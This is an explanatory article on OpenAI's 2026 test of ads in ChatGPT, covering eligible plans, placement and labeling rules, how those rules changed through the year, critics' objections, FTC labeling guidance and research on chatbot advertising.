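# The ChatGPT ad test: format, placement and eligibility rules

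## The ad test, the ChatGPT plans and the documents that set the rules

ChatGPT is OpenAI's conversational AI service. People use it on the web and in apps, either free or on one of several subscription plans. On February 9, 2026, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to some users in the United States. Each ad appears below an answer in a separate block called an ad unit, which is labeled "Sponsored" and contains one advertiser's name, logo, headline, short text, image and link. For instance, someone who asks for recipes may see a meal kit ad below the answer.

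OpenAI's launch post, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), limited the test to logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. The company's stated reason was that keeping these plans fast and reliable takes expensive infrastructure, which ads help pay for. Only some eligible users saw ads at first. The launch post does not mention this, but a message OpenAI posted on X the same day, reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI begins ad testing in the US* (2026), refers to "a subset of free and Go users in the U.S.", and Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* likewise refers to "some U.S. users". An account without ads in February 2026 may therefore have been outside the subset, so its lack of ads is weak evidence that a rule excluded it.

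OpenAI called the program a "test" in February and a "pilot" in March, and by August it wrote that ads had "launched" in further countries. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts the total at 89 countries on October 21, 2026, while The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 for the same expansion.

### The plans and their prices

Whether an account can carry ads depends first on its plan. Go is the newest of the plans that existed at launch. OpenAI introduced it in India in August 2025 and brought it to the United States on January 16, 2026, the day it announced that ads were coming. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026), Go cost $8 a month and allowed ten times as many messages, file uploads and images as the Free plan. By October 8, 2026, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*, both plans offered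 unlimited everyday text chats, and Go's advantage was higher limits on things like image generation, uploads and data analysis.

The other plans have no ads. Plus and Pro are for individuals who want stronger models and want to use them more. Business is a shared workspace for teams of 2 to 200 employees, Enterprise is for larger organizations, and Edu is the education plan.

| Plan | US price at launch, per month | US price in late 2026, per month | Ads |
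|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $0 | Yes, unless the user chooses the Ads-Free option |
| Go | $8 | $8 | Yes |
| Plus | $20 | $20 | No |
| Pro | $200 | $100, $200 or $500 | No |
| Business | $25 a seat | Standard seat $20 with annual billing, $25 with monthly; premium seat $100 or $125 | No |
| Enterprise | By negotiation | By negotiation | No |
| Edu | Not listed | Not listed | No |

OpenAI announced the launch prices of Go, Plus and Pro, while the Business figure comes from Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Go, ad tests*. In the later column, the $20 price for Plus comes from an October 29 copy of OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*, and the three Pro prices come from a November 30 copy of its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. OpenAI listed the Business seats on its site on November 26. Its article on Go refers readers to the pricing page without giving a figure, so the current $8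 comes from a price tracker, CostBench's *All ChatGPT Plans & Pricing*, which last checked it on October 10. Enterprise customers negotiate with the sales team, according to OpenAI's *Pricing* page in June.

All the price changes were to plans without ads. Fritz AI's *ChatGPT Pricing in 2026*, a minor source but one that gives dates, reports that the Business seat fell from $25 to $20 on April 2 and that the $100 Pro plan launched a week later. The $500 plan followed on September 29, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*. Go and Plus prices did not change, so upgrading to avoid ads still costs a Free user $20 a month and a Go subscriber $12 a month more than they already pay. Free users can also remove ads without paying by choosing the Ads-Free option, which gives them fewer messages and fewer tools. Go subscribers do not have that option.

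### Four documents, three of them moving

OpenAI's rules on ads are spread across four documents, and some of their contents are much easier to date than others.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) came out on January 16 under the name of Fidji Simo, who runs the company's applications. It sets out OpenAI's general commitments, including answer independence, the promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It describes the test only as a plan, written more than three weeks before the first ad ran, so it is good evidence of what OpenAI intended but weaker evidence of what it then did. For example, its list of ad-free plans omits Edu, which appears only in the February post.

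The launch post of February 9 turned that plan into rules for who takes part in the test, how OpenAI picks an ad, what advertisers learn and what users can control. OpenAI has since added three updates about new countries above the original text, on March 26, May 7 and August 11. The page is now dated August 11, 2026, so citing it by that date would place the launch rules six months too late. The February text appears unchanged. It still contains, word for word, several phrases that Axios quoted from OpenAI on launch day, including "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics".

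The working details are in OpenAI's Help Center article, *Ads in ChatGPT*, which explains where ads appear and how many, how the company ranks them, which chats never carry them, what each item in an ad's menu does, and how to switch to the Ads-Free option. It is also the document that OpenAI can change with the least trace. A copy from October 23, 2026 says only "Updated: yesterday", with no calendar date or list of revisions. For some of the launch rules, the best remaining record is therefore what other people wrote at the time. TechTactician's *ChatGPT Ads Are Rolling Out* lists the sessions that carried no ads in February, and Gend's *Ads in ChatGPT* records the limit of one ad unit at a time. Both are small sites summarizing OpenAI's material, so they are decent evidence for the substance of a rule but poor evidence for its exact wording.

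OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) is the longest and most formal of the four. Its placement policy covers which conversations may carry an ad, and its ad content policy covers which products and messages a business may advertise. Two other parts set standards for advertisers and describe how OpenAI reviews ads and enforces the rules. The page does list its versions, from v1.0 in March 2026 to v1.7 in November, with the month of each and a line or two on what changed, but it does not keep the superseded wording. Because v1.0 dates from March, the test ran for its first weeks before OpenAI had published any such policy. The main public text on which conversations were off limits in February is one sentence of the launch post.

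OpenAI edits the launch post, the Help Center article and the Ad policies in place, so old sentences can remain beside newer ones that contradict them. The launch post still excludes ads near "regulated topics", although OpenAI told advertisers in April that medical, legal and financial advice no longer ruled out ads by default. Words like "now" and "currently" can also refer to a date earlier than the latest revision. In the Ad policies of November 20, 2026, after seven revisions, OpenAI still describes whole categories of advertising as "currently restricted or disallowed at launch". Related pages can be outdated too. On October 8, eight months into the test, OpenAI's article on Go still included the sentence "We may start testing ads in ChatGPT Go in the future."

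A quoted rule therefore needs the date of the document's version or, if the version is undated, the date of the copy. OpenAI does not say which of the four documents takes precedence. Where they disagree about current practice, the later and more specific text is probably the better guide.

### The order in which the rules apply

OpenAI does not publish the internal sequence of its ad system, but the rules fall into a natural order when one follows a single message from a signed-in user. As of late 2026 it runs like this:

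1. The account must be eligible, which means that it is on the Free or Go plan in a country with ads, has not switched to the Ads-Free option, and does not belong to someone under 18 according to either the user's stated age or age prediction, a model that estimates this from account and behavior signals.
2. The conversation must be eligible, so it cannot be a Temporary Chat, a sensitive user context (a conversation about personal hardship, health or vulnerability) or a brand-unsafe context (one on a subject, such as violence or politics, that OpenAI treats as unsuitable for advertisers).
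3. There must be an ad that OpenAI has approved and that its system finds relevant, with relevance and advertisers' bids both counting if several ads compete.
4. ChatGPT displays the ad with a Sponsored label, apart from the answer and normally below it.
5. The user can hide the ad, report it, find out why it appeared or ask ChatGPT about it, and can change the settings that govern later ads.

The third step combines ad approval and ad selection, which happen at different times. Before an ad can run anywhere, OpenAI reviews the advertiser, the ad and the page it links to, mostly with automated systems. It chooses among approved ads later, when there is a conversation to match. The placement and ad content policies set the rules for the second step and for ad approval, and the Help Center article covers most of the rest.

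In an example from OpenAI's launch post, a user asks for help planning a potluck, and an ad for an enchilada kit from a made-up grocer appears below the tips. The ad would not have appeared if the user had a Plus account or if no approved advertiser had anything relevant to offer. It probably would not have appeared if the user had said that the meal was for a funeral and that they were struggling with the loss, because OpenAI lists grief among its examples of personal vulnerability, though a passing reference to grief would not necessarily block ads. The tips should be unaffected in all these cases, because OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model.

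### The rules at launch

The table gives the rules as of February 9, 2026. The row on excluded sessions comes from TechTactician, the row on position and number comes from Gend, and the rest come from OpenAI's launch post.

| Subject | Rule on February 9, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Country | United States only |
| Accounts with ads | Logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans |
| Plans without ads | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise, Edu |
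| Users under 18 | No ads if the user gives an age under 18 or OpenAI predicts one |
| Sessions without ads | Logged-out use, Temporary Chats, the Atlas browser, and after image generation |
| Conversations without ads | Those near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics |
| Choice of ad | Match with the conversation's topic, past chats and past interactions with ads; the most relevant ad first |
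| Position and number | Below the answer, one ad unit at a time |
| Label | "Sponsored", with visual separation from the answer |
| Influence on answers | None |
| Data for advertisers | Aggregate figures only, such as views and clicks |
| Controls | Dismiss an ad, give feedback, see why it appeared, delete ad data, manage ad personalization |
| Ways to avoid ads | Upgrade to Plus or Pro, or accept fewer daily messages on the Free plan |

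## How OpenAI presented the plan in January 2026

Most of the launch rules first appeared in the January 16 post that Fidji Simo signed. She opened with the idea that everyone could soon have a "personal super-assistant", and that who gets access to one will decide whether AI widens opportunity or reinforces existing divides. She then announced that Go, already available in 171 countries, was coming to the United States. After that, she wrote that OpenAI planned to test ads on the Free and Go plans "in the coming weeks" so that more people could use ChatGPT without paying, or with fewer limits.

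"We're not launching ads yet," Simo wrote further down. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X, "We are starting to test ads", as quoted in afaqs!'s *OpenAI to test ads on ChatGPT's free and Go tiers* (2026). Simo's statement was the accurate one, because American Go subscribers had the plan without ads for about three and a half weeks.

### Altman's earlier remarks and the need for revenue

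Altman had spoken against ads for years. In a 2024 talk at Harvard, he called them a "last resort" as a business model and said he found combining them with AI "uniquely unsettling". He argued that ads set a user's interests against those of the company providing the service. Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) dates the talk to October 2024, but it was probably part of the May campus visit covered in Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper* (2024).

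Altman's later remarks, collected in Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT pivot*, became gradually friendlier to advertising. In March 2025 he still disliked ads but suggested a fee of about 2% on purchases people found through Deep Research, a ChatGPT research tool, with no payment for placement. By mid-2025 he was "not totally against" advertising. Later he told the newsletter Stratechery that he loved Instagram's ads and that OpenAI could probably make an ad product that was "a net win to the user".

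The January plan did not strictly contradict Altman's description of ads at Harvard as a last resort, since that left ads open as an option. But the phrase implies that other sources of money have fallen short, and Simo did not present the plan that way. She called the subscription and enterprise businesses "already strong" and described ads as one part of a diverse revenue model.

Outside reports made OpenAI's need for revenue look more pressing. The Lowdown Blog (2026), reposting an Ars Technica article, cited documents that The Wall Street Journal obtained in November 2025. OpenAI expected to burn about $9 billion that year on $13 billion of revenue. It had committed about $1.4 trillion to data centers and chips, and did not expect a profit until 2030. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users paid for a subscription. Revenue was growing fast, though. In *A business that scales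 with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), put annualized revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year) at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025.

Ads were not expected to close that gap in their first year. An internal document cited by Search Engine Land forecast $1 billion in 2026 from "free user monetization", and *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report of "low billions". Simo told the journalist Alex Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT*, that ads would remain a minority of revenue for "probably forever". PPC Land (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed the project in December, when Altman issued a "code red" that moved staff to improving ChatGPT. OpenAI announced the plan about six weeks later.

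### The five principles

Simo's post lists five principles, with one to three sentences on each. She gives no measurement for any of them and names no one outside OpenAI who would check them.

**Mission alignment.** OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a theoretical future AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, benefits all of humanity. It promised that its advertising would always support that mission and make AI more accessible. This is a statement of motive, and almost any use of the money would fit it. OpenAI did not say what share of ad revenue would go to the Free plan, or that message limits would rise as ad revenue grew. By October 2026 it had lifted the limits for everyday text chats, but outsiders cannot tell whether ads paid for the change.

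**Answer independence.** Simo wrote, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." She added that OpenAI optimizes answers for helpfulness and that ads are always separate and clearly labeled. On X, she and Altman both called this the most important principle.

Anyone with a screenshot can check whether ads are labeled and separated from answers. Checking whether ads influence the answers is much harder. A tester can ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads, but ChatGPT's answers vary between runs, so detecting a small bias takes many repetitions. If OpenAI changed the underlying model to favor advertisers, the change would probably affect both groups of accounts, so comparing them would not reveal it.

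Altman also worded the promise more broadly than Simo did. He said OpenAI "will not accept money to influence the answer", which covers any payment, while Simo's wording covers only ads. If a company paid OpenAI to give its material more weight in training, that would break Altman's promise but perhaps not Simo's.

OpenAI promised to keep conversations "private from advertisers" and never to sell them users' data. The promise did not stop OpenAI from using the conversations itself, which the plan required because a system has to process a conversation to match ads to it. Advertisers can check part of this promise because they know what reports they get, but users cannot see where their data goes and have to rely on OpenAI's word or on a regulator that can demand records.

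**Choice and control** is the easiest principle to test, because most of it describes settings. Users can turn off personalization and clear the data used for ads, and OpenAI will "always offer a way to not see ads", including an ad-free paid plan. If the company put unavoidable ads on every plan, everyone could see that it had broken this promise. But it didn't promise a price, so a single ad-free plan at $200 a month would satisfy the wording. Simo also didn't say whether turning off personalization would stop ads based on the current conversation. Only OpenAI can confirm that the ad data a user clears is actually deleted.

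**Long-term value.** OpenAI said that it does not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and that it puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue. A company could ignore time spent and still tune a product for other measures of engagement, such as daily visits or the number of messages. Two days after Simo's post, Friar wrote that daily and weekly user numbers were still setting records, and described a cycle in which adoption brings revenue and revenue pays for the computing power behind better models. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to want frequent use. That is compatible with the principle, since people may come back because the product is useful. Outsiders have almost no way to check what a company optimizes for, except through leaks, court documents or the accounts of former employees.

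### The two mockups

Simo illustrated the plan with two sets of mockups. In the first, ChatGPT gives recipes for a Mexican dinner party, and a labeled ad for a hot sauce from "Harvest Groceries" appears below them. The ads OpenAI launched in February looked much like this.

The second set shows a user who has asked about a trip to Santa Fe, New Mexico, and sees a sponsored listing for desert cottages called "Pueblo & Pine". The next screen shows a follow-up chat with a box for typing questions. Simo wrote that people might "soon" be able to ask an ad questions directly before deciding whether to buy.

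Simo did not explain who would write the replies in such a chat or whether answer independence would cover them. If ChatGPT's model wrote them using material from the cottage owner, the advertiser would be shaping them by design. This need not be deceptive, since the user would be deliberately opening a labeled chat with an advertiser rather than receiving a hidden plug. But most of the post describes a static ad at the bottom of an answer, and its reassurances fit that format best. OpenAI left the Santa Fe screens out of the February post and mentioned only "additional formats" that it would support over time.

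### What changed by February 9

OpenAI kept all five headings in the launch post but rewrote nearly everything under them.

| Subject | January 16 | February 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for choosing an ad | The current conversation | The conversation's topic, past chats and past interactions with ads |
| Ways to avoid ads | Always some way, including a paid plan | Upgrade to Plus or Pro, or stay on Free with fewer daily messages |
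| What advertisers receive | No conversations; OpenAI never sells them user data | No chats, chat history, memories or personal details; aggregate figures only |
| Purpose of ads | Support the AGI mission and wider access | Help pay for infrastructure and wider access |
| Time spent in ChatGPT | OpenAI does not optimize for it | Not mentioned |
| Trust and revenue | Trust and user experience come first | Maintaining trust is a goal; no ranking against revenue |
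| Minors and sensitive topics | No ads | No ads, in the same words |

The new basis for choosing ads probably mattered most to users. Someone who had read only the January post could reasonably think that a chat about running shoes on Monday would not affect Tuesday's ads, but under the February rules it could. The January wording was not exactly false, since Simo was describing what OpenAI planned "to start", and her promise that users could clear their ad data suggests that the company already meant to store some. But she did not mention past chats, and OpenAI did not point out the addition in February, when it wrote that the test put the earlier principles "into practice".

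The free opt-out was a change in users' favor. Simo's phrase "including a paid tier" had allowed for a free option, but she had not announced one.

OpenAI later removed some of the January promises but kept their headings. Under long-term value, it now wrote that ads can help people who are comparing options or working toward a decision. Friar had similarly argued on January 18 that relevant options have real value to people who are close to a decision. OpenAI removed the two sentences about time spent and revenue. It also removed the promise never to sell data to advertisers, although the longer list of things advertisers cannot see includes much of what that promise covered.

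OpenAI did not retract any of this, and it referred back to the January principles, which implied that they still held. But at the end of the February post, it listed only independent answers, private conversations and user control under "What will always remain true". On March 26, it called those three its "core principles".

### Objections and replies

Demis Hassabis, who runs the competing lab Google DeepMind, was an early critic. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said he was "a little bit surprised" by how fast OpenAI had moved and warned that rushing ads into assistants could damage trust, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026). He also suggested that OpenAI might need the money. Friar replied that "early is a weird word," according to AdExchanger's *AI Ad Revenue Drama Sweeps Davos; A Higher Threads Count* (2026). She said that ad businesses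 only work at scale and that ChatGPT, with 800 million weekly users, was far larger than many companies had been when they started selling ads.

On a Davos panel on January 21, Friar gave a broader defense of the ads. She argued that OpenAI needs a strong business model to bring AI to more people because its mission is AGI for humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’*, 2026). Her arguments explain why OpenAI wanted ads and why they might make money, but they do not address the worry about trust. Hassabis was hardly a neutral critic, though, because Google already ran ads in its AI search summaries, and its advertising business, worth $265 billion a year by Goldman's figure, made it easier to keep its Gemini assistant free of them.

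Senator Edward Markey (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, raised more specific objections. On January 22 he sent Altman nine questions and asked for answers by February 12. He sent letters to six other technology companies the same day, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). Markey acknowledged that placing ads below answers was an important safeguard, but he saw a gap in the rule on sensitive topics. OpenAI had said that no ad would appear near a conversation about mental health, but not that it wouldn't use that conversation to choose ads later. He asked whether someone who had turned to ChatGPT in a crisis might later see ads based on that conversation. He also asked how OpenAI would select users for the test, and whether it had any commercial deals that would influence how it trains ChatGPT.

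In its launch post, published three days before Markey's deadline, OpenAI confirmed that it would use past chats and that Free users could opt out, but did not say whether it would leave sensitive chats out of later ad selection. That omission made Markey's crisis example more pressing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* had raised a more basic doubt about the same rule, asking how ChatGPT could reliably recognize a sensitive topic among the billions of personal questions it receives.

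The most visible attack came from Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude. Its Super Bowl campaign included four satirical commercials, titled "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation", and used the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", according to Fortune (2026). None of the commercials named OpenAI. Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) describes one in which a young man asks a muscular trainer how to get a six-pack quickly. The trainer answers like a chatbot, asks for his details, and then promotes insoles with a discount code.

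Altman replied on X on February 4. He called the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest", and wrote, "Our most important principle for ads says that we won’t do exactly this". He added that OpenAI had to reach billions of people who cannot pay for subscriptions, while Anthropic sold "an expensive product to rich people". He was right about the format, because the trainer's plug is part of the advice itself and OpenAI had promised to keep ads out of answers.

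Anthropic's written case was stronger than its commercials, and Altman's reply did not address it. In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic argued that even ads kept separate from the answers give a developer a reason to maximize how long people use a product and how often they return. It also argued that advertising tends to expand once a company builds it into revenue targets, so that boundaries blur over time. This prediction came from a competitor that earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts. Anthropic acknowledged that other companies might reasonably decide differently and that it might one day revisit its own policy. OpenAI's best answer to the point about engagement was its January promise on time spent, which it left out of the launch post five days after Altman's reply.

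In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, John Battelle (2026) reviewed the launch pledges the day after ads began. He thought the ads looked harmless enough, much like the first ones on Google and Facebook. He summarized the privacy pledge as saying that OpenAI would not sell people's data but would "lease it in aggregate" and still target ads at them individually. "Lease" is imprecise, since advertisers get performance figures and no user data. But Battelle was right that OpenAI can make money from what it knows about a user without sharing it.

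He also saw a loophole in OpenAI's statement that it would "evolve our advertising program" with new formats and new ways for businesses to reach users. The same post permanently rules out letting ads change answers, but the statement leaves almost everything else about the ads open to change. In a later post, *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*, OpenAI again promised to stay true to its principles and said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users.

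Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI working on pricing and early safety policies, resigned on the day the ads started. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported her departure, and her New York Times essay also ran in DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. Hitzig does not consider ads immoral, and she expected the first ones to follow the principles. She worried about later versions because OpenAI was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She cited Facebook as a precedent because it had promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then let both promises erode. She also cited reports that OpenAI already optimized for daily active users, a practice its promise about time spent would not rule out.

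Hitzig wanted a binding structure, "not a blog post of principles." One example was a board of independent experts and user representatives that would decide which conversational data may be used for advertising and what counts as a material change of policy. She also suggested a surcharge on businesses that use AI in place of employees, to subsidize cheap access for everyone else, and a trust or cooperative that would control users' data on their behalf.

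In her February 11 interview with Heath, Simo said that ChatGPT's ads would look much more like Google's, which respond to what a person is trying to find, than like the Facebook system she had helped build. That describes the January plan well, because it tied ads to the current conversation, but it fits the February rules less well, because under them OpenAI also learns about a person from their past chats and reactions to ads.

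## Where the ad appears, how it is labeled and how many are shown

The first ads appeared in a box under the finished answer, as in the simpler of OpenAI's January mockups. OpenAI had said in its January post that it would place ads "at the bottom of answers". In February it promised that every ad would be "clearly labeled as sponsored and visually separated from the organic answer", meaning the unpaid text that ChatGPT writes.

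### What the user sees

In the picture that accompanied OpenAI's potluck example from February, a box marked "Sponsored" appears below the "potluck power tips", as the caption in eWeek's *The Ads Are Here* (2026) calls them. The box is from an invented grocer, Heirloom Groceries, and shows one product, the La Mesa Roja Enchilada Kit, with its price and cooking time. A short note says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that chats stay private.

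OpenAI's Help Center article for advertisers lists the ad unit's name, logo, headline, text, image and link, but not the label or the note, apparently because OpenAI adds those itself. If so, an advertiser can't reword or leave out the label. The list also doesn't include the enchilada kit's price and cooking time, so an advertiser using the standard format would have to fit them into the headline or text.

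The layout separates the ad from the answer, but their subjects overlap because OpenAI picks the ad to suit the conversation. If the answer's tips suggest bringing a hot main dish, an ad for an enchilada kit right below them can read like the next tip, and only the box and the label distinguish it. Users rely on the box and label more when the ad closely matches the conversation.

OpenAI says ChatGPT's model cannot see which ad a user is looking at by default, so it may be unable to answer someone who types "how many people does that feed?" under the enchilada ad. The user first has to share the ad with ChatGPT through the ad's menu.

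### The one-ad rule

Neither of OpenAI's first two posts limits the number of ads. In January the company described showing an ad when there was "a relevant sponsored product or service", but the singular wording does not commit it to showing only one. In February it wrote that if several advertisers matched, it would pick the one "most relevant to your chat to show you first". The word "first" implies that another ad may follow, but OpenAI did not say whether that ad would appear in the same place or under a later answer.

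The limit comes from the Help Center, where, as of late October 2026, OpenAI tells users they will see "one ad unit that may contain one or multiple images" below a response. OpenAI probably added the part about multiple images later, because it only opened its multi-image format to advertisers in October. Gend's summary is still the best record of the February version, and OpenAI's original sentence may have been narrower or looser than the current one.

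The rule applies to each response separately, so a chat with ten answers could carry ten ads. Neither of OpenAI's posts nor the Help Center article sets a maximum per conversation or per day, and outside testers would have to measure how often ads actually appear. The rule also doesn't limit how much an ad unit can hold. At launch, each unit held one advertiser, one product and one picture, so it made little difference which of these OpenAI was counting. The distinction began to matter when OpenAI started putting several products or pictures into a unit.

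OpenAI also still uses the word "first" in the Help Center, where it explains that relevance and bids help decide "which ad to show first". The two statements are consistent if the losing ads are shown with a later answer. That is the most natural reading, though OpenAI does not say so explicitly.

### Places without ads

At launch, OpenAI also kept ads out of certain parts of ChatGPT for users on every plan. TechTactician's list of these parts matches the one in *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT*, a post on a software vendor's blog. Both are secondhand and may well draw on the same Help Center text, so their agreement is only modest evidence. The later column is based on the late-October Help Center article.

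| Part of ChatGPT | February 2026 | Late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary Chats | No ads | No ads |
| Image generation | No ads | Ads in testing while ChatGPT makes the image |
| Atlas browser | No ads | Not mentioned |
| Logged-out use | No ads | Ads possible |

The only exclusion that clearly still applies is the one for Temporary Chats, which neither use nor update ChatGPT's memory. People on the Free and Go plans can ask a question in a Temporary Chat without seeing an ad, and they don't have to change their plan or settings to do so.

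It is unclear whether ads appear in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with ChatGPT built in. OpenAI may have started showing them there, or it may just have shortened the article. Testing Atlas would be more reliable than relying on the February rule.

### How the format changed

OpenAI started with one plain format, and by the fall of 2026 it had altered or added to nearly every part of it.

**Larger images and buttons.** In May, OpenAI emailed advertisers that it was "beginning an early test" of a new design on a small subset of ads, according to Digiday's *Brands can now customize how their ads appear in ChatGPT*. The design had a larger image and an optional button with wording such as "shop now", "book now", "sign up" or "learn more". OpenAI was also introducing a shopping format that displayed prices and customer reviews. In its upright version, three or four ads might fit side by side.

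The button and the larger picture did not break any launch rule, but they turned a small card with a link into a card that also had a prompt to act. TechWyse's *OpenAI Adds Overview Tab, Suggested Ad Drafts, and Refreshed Ad Card Format* describes a later redesign of the standard card, which also had larger visual elements, in a more compact layout. The stackable shopping format was a bigger change, because three or four ads in a row would be hard to reconcile with a limit of one.

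At the end of June, OpenAI replaced the label "Sponsored" with "Ad" across ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads To Compete With Google Maps* (2026). The label may also have moved from the top left of the ad box to the right side of the ad unit, according to *ChatGPT Ads* (2026), a page on a German search-marketing site. An AI system wrote that page, with some editorial review, so the move needs to be confirmed with a screenshot.

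This change contradicts the wording of OpenAI's February promise to label ads "as sponsored", which is still in the launch post. The label still serves the promise's purpose, because "Ad" is at least as plain. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on August 31, describes ads as "always clearly labeled and separate from ChatGPT's answers" without specifying the label's wording, so it is consistent with either term.

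Over the summer OpenAI began showing product carousels, ads that place several products in a row at the bottom of the conversation. Digiday's *OpenAI brings product carousels to ChatGPT ads* confirmed the format from screenshots, though OpenAI did not answer its request for comment. The products come from a retailer's catalog, and OpenAI's ad platform, not the retailer, decides whether to show a single product or a carousel.

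A carousel is still one ad unit, so OpenAI can say it has kept to its limit. But a user who saw one enchilada kit in February might now see a kit, a salsa and a serving dish. All the items currently come from a single retailer. Digiday expects competing retailers to appear side by side eventually, though OpenAI has not announced this. That would largely defeat the one-ad rule, because a row of rival sellers is several ads in any ordinary sense.

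**Sponsored Agents.** On September 16, OpenAI announced a test in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that lets people who click an ad chat with an agent, a chatbot that the business sponsors. The test uses the idea behind the Santa Fe mockup from January. It involves some US advertisers, and users can ask about things like a product's specifications and uses, according to 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, published by the South Korean outlet iNews24. OpenAI labels these chats as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier conversation.

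So the February rule on separation still holds up to the user's click. After that, the ad becomes a conversation that looks and works much like ChatGPT, the product it is supposed to be separate from. Privacy also works differently there. According to the Help Center article, advertisers will see the messages users send them through an ad, but nothing else those users have written.

The largest departure from the launch rules came on October 5, when OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual ad format that shows a product, its use or the experiences it makes possible. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI planned to begin testing the format later that month in the United States with a first group of advertisers, "initially during image generation", which leaves room for other placements.

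While ChatGPT generates a picture that a user has requested, several images from one advertiser appear on the screen. Selecting the ad opens the advertiser's link. The ad disappears when the picture is ready. OpenAI's mockup again uses Heirloom, this time with product images and "Learn more" buttons.

OpenAI released the multi-image format to advertisers as an open beta on October 26 in Ads Manager, its self-service tool. Each ad has four to six square images that all link to the same web page, and "Learn more" is the only button available, according to OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads*. Unlike the carousel, the format can't send people to four different products. Schwartz (2026) reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* that by November 10 the ads seemed to be live for users who asked for an image.

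The visual ad departs from the launch rule on position because it appears before the finished result, not below it. It also ends the exclusion of image generation, although that is debatable because TechTactician described the old rule as no ads *after* image generation, and this ad is gone by then. Still, someone who read in February that making images was free of ads would be surprised to see one.

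OpenAI describes the ad during generation and the ad below a response as two placements, but does not say whether a user can get both for one request. If so, the user would see two ads for a single answer, though still only one on the screen at a time.

These ads are probably hard to ignore because a person waiting for a picture has nothing else to look at, whereas an ad under an answer competes with the text the user came to read. This is also the only time people expect an image to appear in ChatGPT, so someone glancing at the screen could mistake the advertiser's picture for the start of their own. OpenAI guards against this by labeling the ad and making it disappear, but anyone who wants to see it again then has to find it in the ad history in their settings.

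The Ads-Free option for free users removes image generation, so they have to pay for a plan such as Plus to make images without ads.

### What US rules ask for

The US has no federal rule specifically for labeling ads in chatbots. The general law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, applies this ban to ads that resemble other content. Its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) treats an ad as deceptive if its format misleads reasonable consumers about its commercial nature or source and this is likely to affect what they do.

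The agency judges the overall impression an ad gives, not just whether it has a label, and considers how closely the ad resembles the material around it and how easily people can tell the two apart. If a disclosure is needed, it must use simple wording that people can notice, read and understand. An ad that is obviously an ad may not need a label.

By this standard, the launch format looks fairly safe because it has its own box, a company's name and logo, and a label. The visual ads and the Sponsored Agents need more care because they look more like what ChatGPT produces. In *Native Advertising*, its 2015 guide for businesses, the FTC also advises disclosing again on the page that opens after a click, so a label on the original ad would not necessarily be enough for an agent chat.

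The guide is also relevant to the June change of label, because it lists "Ad" among the terms that people are likely to understand. It is more cautious about phrases like "Sponsored by [company]", because readers may think that the company paid for the content but did not create or influence it. "Sponsored" alone, on a box with a product in it, is less likely to be misread that way, but "Ad" is safer.

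In 2013 letters to search engine companies, FTC staff recommended putting the label for paid results directly in front of the ad or in the upper left corner of the ad block, since people read from left to right and may miss a label on the right. If the German page is correct, OpenAI moved its label from a position the staff recommended to the right. The letters are guidance, not binding law, and a single small card is easier to take in than a long block of search results. Even so, the new position seems worse than the old one, though the new wording seems clearer.

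### What experiments found

Experiments on chatbot ads support keeping ads out of the answer, but give much less reason to rely on labels. Tang, Sun, Curran and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked personalized product ads into its replies, and had 179 people use different versions of it. Participants had trouble spotting the ads and rated the replies with unlabeled ads more highly. When the chatbot disclosed the ads, people found them manipulative and intrusive, and trusted the chatbot less.

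That result supports OpenAI's decision to put ads in a separate box, because people can't discount a sales message they haven't noticed. It also shows why companies might be tempted to hide ads, since the hidden ads were the ones people liked. But all the ads in that study appeared inside the replies, so it didn't test how much better a box underneath would have worked.

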